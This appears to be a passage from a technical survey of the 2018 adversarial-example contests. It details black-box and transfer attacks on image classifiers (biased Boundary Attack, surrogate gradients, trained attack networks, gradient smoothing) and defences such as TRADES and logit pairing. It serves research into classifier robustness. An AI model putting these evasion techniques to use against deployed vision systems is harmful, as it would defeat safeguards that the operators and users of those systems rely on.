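The team ttbrunner, which placed second in the targeted track, kept the Boundary Attack but changed how it draws its sideways moves. The original method chooses all directions with equal probability. The team favoured those it expected to work, without ruling out the others.

The first bias was towards low-frequency patterns, in which neighbouring pixels change together. Many defences of 2017 removed fine-grained noise by smoothing or transforming images, so Brunner and colleagues reasoned that coarser patterns would survive better. They generated these patterns with Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for making natural-looking textures.

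The second bias came from surrogates. At each step the team computed a surrogate's gradient and removed the part that points towards or away from the photograph, which leaves a sideways direction. They then mixed it with the random direction:

$$\eta_{\text{biased}} = (1 - w)\,\eta_{\text{random}} + w\,\eta_{\text{surrogate}}$$

At w = 1 the move would be the same as a PGD step on the surrogate, and at w = 0 the surrogate has no influence. The contest entry used 0.5. If the surrogate's gradient is wrong for the target, the random part can still produce useful steps, so the attack gets slower but doesn't fail outright.

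Perlin noise lowered the median L2 change against the contest's top five models from 20.2 to 15.1, and the surrogate gradients lowered it to 9.5. The surrogates were two of the organisers' baseline models, one of them adversarially trained.

Brunner and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, with a third bias they had no time to add to the contest entry. This bias is a mask that concentrates the noise where the current image and the photograph differ most. The table gives the share of 1,000 targeted attacks that reduced the L2 change to below 25.89, with pixel values divided by 255. The surrogate was a network without adversarial training.

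| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD transfer | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 1% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| With Perlin noise | 3% | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| With Perlin noise and mask | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| With all three biases | 4% | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The gains are large at 15,000 queries but small at 1,000, the contest's limit. With 1,000 queries, even the best version succeeded only 10% of the time, hardly more than plain transfer from a weak surrogate. With 500, transfer succeeded more often. This helps explain why transfer won in 2018, because it either succeeds early or fails, while a random search needs thousands of queries to catch up.

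The surrogate gradient on its own raised the success rate at 15,000 queries only from 33% to 38%, a much smaller benefit than in the contest. Brunner and colleagues think the difference may arise because their contest surrogates included an adversarially trained model.

### What the queries were for

All four of these attacks used surrogates, as the table shows.

| Team | Best place | Surrogates | What they supplied | What the queries did |
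|---|---|---|---|---|
| JeromeR | First, untargeted | 11, six adversarially trained | Directions | Measured the distance along each, then refined the best image |
| Petuum-CMU | First, targeted | Two, both adversarially trained | Finished images | Selected the closest that worked |
| csy530216 | Second, untargeted | One, adversarially trained | Starting image | Random search |
| ttbrunner | Second, targeted | Two, one adversarially trained | Preferred direction at each step | Random search |

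The Tianjin University team, which placed fourth in both tracks, also used surrogates. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) describes a later version of its method. The attack follows two paths from the photograph. One increases the surrogate's loss from the start, and the other first decreases it and then increases it, to try to cross the target's boundary at a closer point. After a binary search towards the photograph, the attack removes unnecessary noise. It halves groups of equal pixel changes and then sets about 1% of the values to zero at random, undoing any reduction that restores the correct label. The published version uses the target's loss to decide when to switch from decreasing the surrogate's loss to increasing it. The contest did not reveal the target's loss, so the entry must have made that decision differently.

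A thousand labels are enough to choose among a few dozen good candidates or to improve one of them, but too few to find a good direction from scratch. Access to labels produced stronger attacks, as the organisers expected. Contrary to their expectations, it did not make transfer less important, because labels also remove the main weakness of a transfer attack. An attacker who can check whether an example works can try several surrogates and drop the failures, which nobody could do in 2017.

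The contest's conditions also favoured transfer. Everyone had the same public training images and the organisers' baseline models, so attackers could build surrogates similar to the targets. An attacker facing a commercial service may know neither its training data nor its full list of labels. Brunner and colleagues tried their method on Google's Cloud Vision service and got a picture of a person labelled as a bear after 346 queries, although the change was still visible. Judging by the ImageNet figures, a random search might well have won if the contest had allowed 15,000 queries instead of 1,000.

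### Why adversarially trained surrogates transferred better

JeromeR illustrated the advantage of an adversarially trained surrogate with one example, attacking an adversarially trained DenseNet-161. They reached the target's boundary at a much shorter distance by following the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 than by following that of an ordinary one. Larger experiments have since confirmed the advantage.

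In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs and compared some of them with their ordinary versions. They computed untargeted attacks with a budget of 16 on four surrogates of each kind and tested them on eight targets of each kind. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
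|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against both kinds of target, by about 35 points against adversarially trained targets but only 6 against ordinary ones. The larger gap matters most for 2018, because the contest's three winning defences all used adversarial training. A defence that resists attacks made with ordinary surrogates may offer little protection against attacks made with another defender's model.

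One explanation is that an adversarially trained surrogate responds to the same patterns as an adversarially trained target. An ordinary network uses both robust patterns, which a small change barely affects, and fragile ones, which a small change can easily reverse. Adversarial training makes a network ignore the fragile ones. An attack computed on an ordinary surrogate therefore puts much of its change into patterns that the target ignores, while an attack computed on an adversarially trained surrogate has to alter the robust patterns that both models use. This fits the pieces of pizza and dog faces that appeared in the contest's targeted examples.

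Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found evidence for this in targeted attacks, which transfer only if two models associate similar patterns with the same class. Adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates did not transfer to adversarially trained targets, but success rose substantially as the surrogate was made more robust.

Making the surrogate more robust improved attacks on ordinary targets only up to a point. Training a ResNet-50 to resist very small changes raised targeted success against another convolutional network, Xception, from 46% to 77%. Training it to resist changes ten times as large lowered the success rate to 56%. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate uses too few of the fragile patterns that ordinary targets use.

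Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall geometrically. Adversarial training makes a model's loss smoother, so its gradient changes less from one point to the next. A direction computed at the photograph remains useful further away, which would suit an attack like JeromeR's that follows a straight line. But the training also turns the surrogate's gradient away from that of an ordinary target. The first effect outweighs the second only when the training budget is small. They measured this mainly on ordinary targets, where the second effect should be most harmful.

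The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that the best surrogate depends on the target. JeromeR's mixture of ordinary and adversarially trained models covered both cases but required more queries. Petuum-CMU avoided either extreme in another way, by balancing clean and robust accuracy. Neither team published a comparison that isolates this choice from the rest of its attack, so we can't tell from the contest results alone how much it contributed.

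### Old and new ideas in the winning attacks

Most of the techniques in the winning attacks existed before the 2018 contest. The 2017 winners had already used some adversarially trained surrogates, and the 2018 organisers supplied two baseline transfer attacks that used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The 2018 teams' results made the usefulness of such surrogates much better known.

In September 2018, while the contest was running, Guo, Frank and Weinberger applied low-frequency noise to the Boundary Attack in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. Brunner and colleagues call the paper concurrent with their own work, and the team csy530216 cites it as a reason for using smooth noise.

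*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested whether low-frequency noise helps only because it leaves fewer dimensions to search. It found that the benefit came from the low frequencies themselves, and that the ImageNet defences it tested were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. Later label-only attacks, including *QEBA* (2020), also sample from low frequencies.

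Brendel, Rauber and Bethge suggested in 2017 that the Boundary Attack could learn a better distribution for its random moves or use the history of successful ones. The two runners-up did roughly that. The evolutionary attack took its mathematics from an existing optimisation method, and its novelty was making that method work with only predicted labels and few queries.

DDN was new, and its inventors published it in the same month that the organisers announced the results, but it is a general white-box attack that does not depend on the contest's rules. The attacks that combined surrogates with queries are more specific to the contest. Earlier attacks had added some random sampling to a gradient method, whereas Brunner and colleagues added a surrogate's gradient to a random search. JeromeR took directions from many surrogates, measured each against the target and refined the best result,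 which made good use of a query budget too small for the Boundary Attack alone.

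## The winning defences of the Adversarial Vision Challenge

All three winning defences of 2018 changed how the network was trained and did not alter the input image. The top two entries of 2017, the denoiser and random resizing, had instead altered the image. White-box attacks had since broken both, and the new rules excluded randomness. A denoiser would also have helped less in 2018, because attackers would have received labels from the denoiser and classifier working together. In 2017 they had computed their images without knowing the denoiser was there. A denoiser would also have taken some of the 40 milliseconds that a model had for each image. Adversarial training adds no computation at that stage, and Rony and Hafemann note that their defence changes neither the network's architecture nor its running time.

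### How TRADES splits robust error

Petuum-CMU won with a method called TRADES, after the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues derive it for a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The model gives an image x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is the predicted label. They define three error rates:

- The natural error is the share of images that the model mislabels without any attack.
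- The robust error is the share of images for which the model mislabels at least one image within distance ε, counting the original itself.
- The boundary error is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

Take any image that counts towards the robust error. If the model mislabels the original, the image counts towards the natural error. If the model labels the original correctly, it must mislabel some other image within ε, so the boundary passes between them and the image counts towards the boundary error. No image can do both, so the two rates add up:

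$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

For example, if a model mislabels 12 of 100 clean images and an attacker could make it mislabel another 30, its natural error is 12%, its boundary error is 30% and its robust error is 42%.

The split matters because lowering one part can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

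The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that one exists for photographs. In the example, the correct label changes within a distance of ε, whereas a contest's perturbation budget is supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows. A perfect image classifier could therefore avoid both kinds of error. The evidence for a trade-off in real networks comes from experiments.

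### From error rates to a training objective

A network can't learn directly from a count of errors, because a small change in its parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each part of the robust error with a smoother loss φ that is at least as large. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). For the boundary error, the argument runs

$$R_{\text{bdy}} \;\le\; \Pr[x \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary}] \;=\; \mathbb{E} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')f(x) < 0\} \;\le\; \mathbb{E} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')f(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

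The first step drops the condition that the model labels x correctly. The second uses the fact that x is near the boundary when some x′ within ε gets a score of the opposite sign. The third replaces the count with the loss, which is at least 1 whenever the signs differ. The constant λ is positive, so it doesn't affect the signs.

The final expression compares two of the model's outputs and does not use the correct label y, so it penalises any instability near x, whether or not the model classifies x correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this part of the training could therefore also use unlabelled images.

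Standard theory covers the natural error. With the hinge loss, the full bound is

$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \big(R_\phi - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')f(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where R_φ is the model's average loss on clean images and an asterisk marks the lowest achievable value. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every possible distribution of data. They also checked it on handwritten 1s and 3s, where the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. They call this very small, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to estimate.

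The theorem covers two classes, while the contest had 200. For more classes, Zhang and colleagues use what they describe as a heuristic extension:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and L is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, the second rewards stable outputs near those images, and the weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two.

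Each training step finds the perturbed image x′ and then updates the network:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the image. Without it the search could not start, because the gradient of the second term is zero at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of L(f(x), f(x′)) with respect to x′.
3. Move every pixel value of x′ one small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pull back any value that has left the budget.
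4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in the CIFAR-10 experiments.
5. Change the network's parameters to lower the sum of the two terms.

This is close to ordinary PGD adversarial training, which searches for the image with the highest loss against the correct label. TRADES instead searches for the image that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image.

### What the weight does

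An invented example with two classes shows how the weight affects which model is preferred. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a clean image and 0.4 on the perturbed one, so the attack succeeds. Model B gives it 0.7 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, so the attack fails. The table lists the two loss terms, calculated with natural logarithms, and their weighted sums.

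| Model | Accuracy term | Stability term | Sum at weight 1 | Sum at weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.43 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

Training lowers the sum, so it favours the confident but fragile model A at a weight of 1 and model B at a weight of 6. The two models' sums are equal at a weight of about 1.16.

Zhang and colleagues measured the real effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an L-infinity budget of about 8 and a 20-step white-box PGD attack.

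| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduces clean accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

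On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 had higher clean accuracy (88.6% against 87.3%) and robust accuracy (49.1% against 47.0%) than PGD adversarial training. A weight of 6 raised robust accuracy to 56.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.9%. These figures predate the stronger standard tests that appeared from 2020.

### The winning entry and its lead

The contest's scoring made this balance especially important. Mistakes on clean photographs count as zero distance, so a model that mislabels more than half of the photographs has a median of zero, however robust it is on the rest. If a model labels 60% correctly, only the most fragile sixth of those photographs have distances below its score. At 75% accuracy, the score rises to a point where the most fragile third fall below it.

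This was a danger on Tiny ImageNet. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on it from scratch, using only adversarial examples with a budget of 16. The network's clean accuracy was 41%. It would have scored zero in the contest if it had done no better on the organisers' new photographs.

Petuum-CMU trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 separately with TRADES. According to the team's account in the contest chapter by Brendel and colleagues, the entry added up the networks' logits with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively and chose the class with the highest total. The team also expanded the training set from 100,000 images to 550,000 by adding altered copies of the images, a technique called data augmentation.

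The entry's 11.41% lead over the runner-up is a difference in mean distance, but the contest was decided by the median. If three images have distances of 1, 2 and 3, the mean and the median are both 2. Raising the largest distance to 9 doubles the mean and leaves the median unchanged. Part of the 11.41% could therefore come from photographs that were already hard to attack. Petuum-CMU also came first by the official score, so only the size of its lead is in doubt.

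The figure also reflects the whole entry, including the augmentation and the very deep ResNet-152, and the team published no comparison that isolates the effect of TRADES. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence for the method itself because they compare TRADES with PGD adversarial training under the same attack.

### Wilson: transfer examples and mutual training

Wilson, the Tsinghua team in second place, trained on two kinds of adversarial example. The first came from ordinary white-box PGD with a budget of 4, computed on the network in training. The second came from transfer, and the team made these before the final training:

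1. Train one network on white-box adversarial examples only.
2. Follow the gradients of three other networks to perturb each training image: a VGG11 and an Inception v4 that the team trained, and the organisers' ResNet-18.
3. Stop as soon as the image misleads the network from step 1.
4. Mix the saved images with fresh white-box examples in every training batch.

Ensemble adversarial training makes its transfer examples with one or two steps of fixed size. Wilson's stopping rule instead adapts the size of the change to each image, so fragile images change less than robust ones. The team reports that, despite many attempts, transfer examples made without this rule did not improve performance. This is probably because the contest's attackers also looked for the smallest change that worked, often using surrogate models, so examples that stopped at the decision boundary were closer to what the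 defence would face.

Wilson's other idea, mutual adversarial training, trains several networks together. The networks take turns. When it is network i's turn, it gets an adversarial image x′ while the others get the clean version x. The training then adds this penalty to network i's loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{p}_{-i}(x) \,\big\|\, p_i(x')\big)$$

Here p̄₋ᵢ(x) is the average of the other networks' class probabilities on the clean image, pᵢ(x′) is network i's output on the attacked image, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty in Wilson's method resembles the second term in TRADES, but compares a network with its peers instead of with itself. A network that is wrong about the clean image can therefore learn from others that are right.

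Mutual training probably contributed little to the team's second place. The team found promising results on CIFAR-10 but only marginal gains on Tiny ImageNet, the contest's dataset. Liu later used the same name in *Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) for a method in which robust networks teach one another to resist several kinds of perturbation.

The final entry combined an Inception v4 with two ResNet-18s, one of which did not use mutual training. The team says the ensemble mainly helped to recover clean accuracy, which the median score rewarded and adversarial training had reduced. All of Wilson's experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

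### JeromeR: training on the nearest adversarial example

JeromeR came third with one network, a ResNeXt-50. Instead of training on the worst image inside the budget, the team used the nearest image that the network mislabels:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that the network mislabels } x + \delta$$

At every training step, the team used its fast DDN attack to search for the nearest image that the network mislabelled. If that image was further from the original than a limit ε, they shortened the change to length ε and trained on the result, even if the network still labelled it correctly. The contest entry used a limit of 2.0, with pixel values divided by 255.

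Suppose the nearest mislabelled image is 0.3 away from the original. PGD training with the same limit could use an image up to 2.0 away, while JeromeR's method trains on the one at 0.3. As training pushes the boundary away, the training images move outwards until they reach the limit. The strength of the attack thus adapts to each image, as in Wilson's transfer examples. But an image just across the boundary is not the worst case, so the min-max argument for PGD training doesn't apply. Rony and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments.

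In their CIFAR-10 tests, the network kept 67.6% accuracy under white-box attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a public PGD-trained network. With a budget of 1.0, the figures were 39.9% and 24.4%. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.0% against 87.3%. However, the comparison favours DDN because the PGD network was trained to resist L-infinity changes, while the test used L2 attacks. The results show that JeromeR's method suited a contest scored by L2 distance, but not that training on the nearest adversarial example works better than training on the worst one when both methods use the same distance measure.

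JeromeR started from a network pretrained on full ImageNet and adversarially trained it on Tiny ImageNet for only nine epochs. The pretraining probably protected its accuracy on clean images. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 72.0% accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet images, while a similar one trained from scratch reached 53.5%.

### The baseline that had been state of the art

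The organisers' own robust baseline used adversarial logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had introduced the method four months before the contest opened, and Kurakin was also one of the contest's organisers. They reasoned that adversarial training tells a network that a clean image x and its attacked version x̃ belong to the same class, but not that they are the same picture. Logit pairing adds a penalty for the difference between their logits z:

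$$J + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|_2^2$$

J is the adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, and λ multiplies the penalty here, whereas TRADES divides the penalty by λ. On ImageNet, under targeted white-box attacks with a budget of 16, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy with pairing. Their adversarial training without pairing reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. The training took about six days on 53 machines.

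Their attacks took at most ten steps. In July 2018, the month the contest opened, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD on a released model for up to 1,000 steps (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of the images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier around an image. Gradient attacks therefore needed more steps but still succeeded, which is a form of gradient masking. The researchers also found that the training departed from the min-max objective by including the loss on clean images and by using targeted adversarial examples, which are not the worst a network can face.

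The inventors accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The tested model was a ResNet-50 for images of 64 by 64 pixels, according to the code guide, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3, so the re-evaluation didn't directly disprove it, though a ten-step test was too weak to support it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, 2019) still gave 27.9% as the best earlier result.

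Mosbach and colleagues tested another released model, which its inventors had adapted to Tiny ImageNet. It was a ResNet-50, like the contest's baseline, but may not have been the same model. The table gives its accuracy under targeted PGD attacks with a budget of 16, alongside that of networks they trained themselves. For the last column, they repeated the attack from 100 random starting points and kept the most damaging result.

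| Model | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Released logit pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model is the most robust under the weak attack but far less robust than both adversarially trained models under the strong one. Adding pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The robustness gain was larger, about 4 points, when half of the training images were clean.

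Like logit pairing, TRADES compares outputs on clean and attacked images, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 56.6% to 56.4% when Zhang and colleagues increased their attack from 20 steps to 1,000. One likely reason is that TRADES searches for the image that maximises its penalty. Logit pairing penalises the difference at an image chosen for another purpose, so large differences can remain elsewhere inside the budget.

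The baseline was more useful to attackers. Kannan and colleagues had used a logit pairing model as a surrogate and lowered the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. The re-evaluation doesn't weaken that finding, because the attack succeeded whether or not the surrogate was robust.

In the comparison that Brendel and colleagues made after the contest, the winning defences did much better than this baseline, but the baseline's use as a surrogate also affects that comparison. Two of the five baseline attacks computed their gradients on the baseline network, and csy530216's attack took its starting image from it. When the target was the baseline itself, these attacks had its exact gradients, which they lacked for the winners' models. Part of the winners' advantage under these supposedly label-only attacks therefore came from the secrecy of their models.

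## GeekPwn's online contest of 2018: transfer attacks and feature denoising

While the Adversarial Vision Challenge was running, another contest returned to the 2017 format, in which attacks can't query the defences and have to work by transfer. The host was GeekPwn, a device and software hacking contest that the Chinese security company KEEN had run since 2014. In April, GeekPwn (2018) announced the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped organise the 2017 contest, directed it with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Registration ran from 10 May to 31 August, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), an article that GeekPwn supported.

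CAAD took place online and had the same three tracks as the earlier contests. Nearly a hundred teams took part, and GeekPwn (2018) published the final ranking in November. GeekPwn also staged live contests in Las Vegas and Shanghai.

| Place | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU |
| 2 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL |
| 3 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126 |

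The team ysharma1126 consisted of Yash Sharma, Tien-Dung Le and Moustafa Alzantot. FAIR & JHU came from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, and TSAIL was the Tsinghua team that had won every track in 2017. Prizes totaled about $100,000. Each track paid $16,000, $9,000 and $6,000 for the top three places, and ysharma1126 won $38,000 in all.

### Larger changes and less time

Sharma and colleagues explain that the rules differed from those of 2017 in two ways that mattered to attackers. The L-infinity budget was fixed at 32, twice the largest budget of 2017, and everyone knew it in advance. A change of that size, an eighth of the range from black to white, is usually easy to see. Attacks also had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, or one second per image. In 2017 they had five seconds per image (500 seconds for 100 images), although on a slower GPU.

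The shorter time limit hurt attacks that compute gradients for each image. To meet it, Sharma's team had to cut the momentum attack that won in 2017 from ten steps to seven, keeping its eight surrogates. This version came seventh in a development round with the larger budget.

### The all-or-nothing criterion

Defences faced a much stricter rule than in 2017. An image counted as correct only if the defence gave the right label to every attack's version of it. For a defence d, a set of attacks A and N images with correct labels y, the score is

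$$\mathrm{Score}(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \; \mathbf{1}\{d(a(x_k)) = y_k\}$$

The 2017 contest averaged each defence's results over the attacks. Its organisers later computed a worst-case score, but this was also more lenient, because it used only the single attack that did the most damage over the whole set of images. If five attacks each fool a defence on two of ten images, and no two fool it on the same image, the average and worst-case scores are both 80%, but the all-or-nothing score is 0%.

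Adding attacks can only lower a defence's score or leave it unchanged, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks were used and how varied they were. This scoring method also rewards attacks that succeed on unusual images, whereas an average would hide those successes.

Xie and four co-authors, the team behind FAIR & JHU, applied the rule to TSAIL's guided denoiser, the defence that had averaged 95.3% in 2017. They ran that year's five best attacks with a budget of 32. The denoiser's accuracy fell to 0.04%, which would be about 20 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Part of the drop must come from the doubled budget. Without the two most damaging attacks, accuracy was 13.4%.

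Those two attacks, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks and an entrant called toshi-k, had placed only fourth and fifth in 2017. Preferred Networks had trained a network to produce the perturbations, and toshi-k had smoothed the gradients. The winner of both attack tracks in 2018 used the same two ideas.

### Attack networks trained in advance

Most attacks compute new gradients for every photograph. Preferred Networks instead trained a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs an adversarial version of it, an approach that researchers call an adversarial transformation network. Akiba, in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, describes the training as a loop:

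1. The attack network turns a photograph into an adversarial image.
2. An existing classifier labels that image.
3. Backpropagation through the classifier shows how each pixel value affects the loss.
4. Backpropagation continues into the attack network and changes its parameters, so that its next images mislead the classifier more.

The company trained its network on 128 GPUs, against eight classifiers and for every whole-number budget from 4 to 16. Once trained, the network needs one forward pass per image and no gradients. Kurakin and colleagues recorded a median of 76 seconds for 100 images, compared with 423 seconds for the momentum attack. The network would therefore have met CAAD's time limit even on the older hardware.

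The network wiped out fine textures in the images, such as a panda's fur, and added patterns like jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then labelled the images "jigsaw puzzle", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although nobody had trained the network to produce this label. Akiba also mentions that another participant ranked the 2017 attacks with a method similar to PageRank, and that the network came first. It was apparently better against strong defences than its fourth place suggests.

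For the untargeted track of CAAD, Sharma's team took such a network, trained for budgets up to 16, and doubled the changes it made. If G(x) is the network's output for photograph x, the attack submits

$$x' = x + 2\,\big(G(x) - x\big)$$

with pixel values kept between 0 and 255. The team probably didn't train the network itself. Its report says that no trained network was available for the targeted track and that the team lacked the resources to train one, while Preferred Networks had published the code for its untargeted attack. Doubling is a crude step, but an untargeted attack only has to leave the correct class, and a larger change in a bad direction usually does more harm.

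The table gives success rates on 1,000 development images with a budget of 32. The momentum attack is the seven-step version.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarially trained network | NASNet | Guided denoiser | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 72.8% | 15.2% | 33.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Momentum | 100% | 98.5% | 92.9% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Doubled network output | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

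Not all of these test transfer. Both strong attacks used Inception v3 and the adversarially trained network as surrogates, and the two 2017 defences run partly on the same classifiers. NASNet, an ordinary network, is the only target entirely new to both attacks. The momentum attack already succeeded against it 92.9% of the time, so the advantage of the trained network is clearest against defences that alter the image.

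Sharma and colleagues attribute the win to the time limit, because training a network beforehand can use any amount of computation. The larger perturbation budget probably mattered too. *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* (2018), by Xiaoyi Dong, Zhang and Yu of the University of Science and Technology of China, explains that the runners-up also used attack networks. In its tests, a trained network did better than the momentum attack on an unseen model only when the perturbation budget was larger than about 8, after which its success rate rose steeply to 99%.

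During training, they added random noise to the images before the classifiers labelled them, so that the network had to learn changes that still work after small disturbances. Their network, trained against only Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 16, fooled two ensemble adversarially trained models 83% and 80% of the time. Without the noise, the rates were 58% and 47%, and the momentum attack's rates were 13% and 11%.

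For the contest, they trained their network against ten models. They capped the loss for each model to stop the network from concentrating on the easiest ones. Once an image misled a model by a wide margin, the network gained nothing more by misleading that model further. They say their two entries came second and third, while GeekPwn lists TSAIL third.

Strong resizing weakened their attack. They enlarged images from 299 to 399 pixels a side, reduced them to 199 and restored them to 299, which discards more than half of the original detail. The attack's success rate against Inception ResNet v2 fell from 93% to 34%. The momentum attack's rate fell less, from 38% to 25%, but remained lower.

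### Smoothing the gradient

For the targeted track, Sharma's team had no trained network and had to improve the momentum attack. In 2017 TSAIL had found that targeted examples didn't transfer, and the extra budget didn't help. Even after 1,000 steps, far more than the rules allowed, the momentum attack reached the chosen label for only 0.52% of images on NASNet and none on the guided denoiser.

A Gaussian filter helped by replacing each value in the gradient with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. Because the attack then uses only the signs, this can change the perturbation a great deal. For example, if a row of gradient values is 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, the attack would alternately raise and lower the pixels. If each inner value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, all three inner values become 1, and the attack raises all three pixels instead of alternating.

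The table gives targeted success rates after ten steps, about the most that CAAD's time limit allowed.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarially trained network | NASNet | Guided denoiser | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothing | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
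| With both | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Smoothing alone raised the attack's success rate on the guided denoiser from 0% to 62.9%. This mainly shows that the denoiser removed ordinary perturbations but let smooth ones through. TSAIL had trained it on the output of standard gradient attacks, which looks like fine noise. The improvement on NASNet, from 0.12% to 29.6%, is better evidence of transfer, because the guided denoiser wasn't a wholly unknown defence. The attack's surrogates included at least one of the four classifiers behind the denoisers.

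Random resizing at every step also works, given enough steps. With 1,000 steps it reached 71.5% on NASNet and 68.9% on the denoiser, but with ten it achieved almost nothing. Combined with smoothing, it helped even in ten steps, though it lowered the success rate against the surrogates. The final entry therefore resized the image in only half of the steps. It also dropped Inception v3 and attacked all five publicly released adversarially trained networks, since the team expected few defenders to use an ordinary network.

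On the code page *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k had already listed smoothing among the modifications that earned fifth place in the untargeted track, and remarked that it sometimes made targeted attacks worse. The budget probably explains the different result in 2018. A smoothed step no longer follows the direction that raises the target label's score fastest, but a budget of 32 allows large enough changes to the image to compensate.

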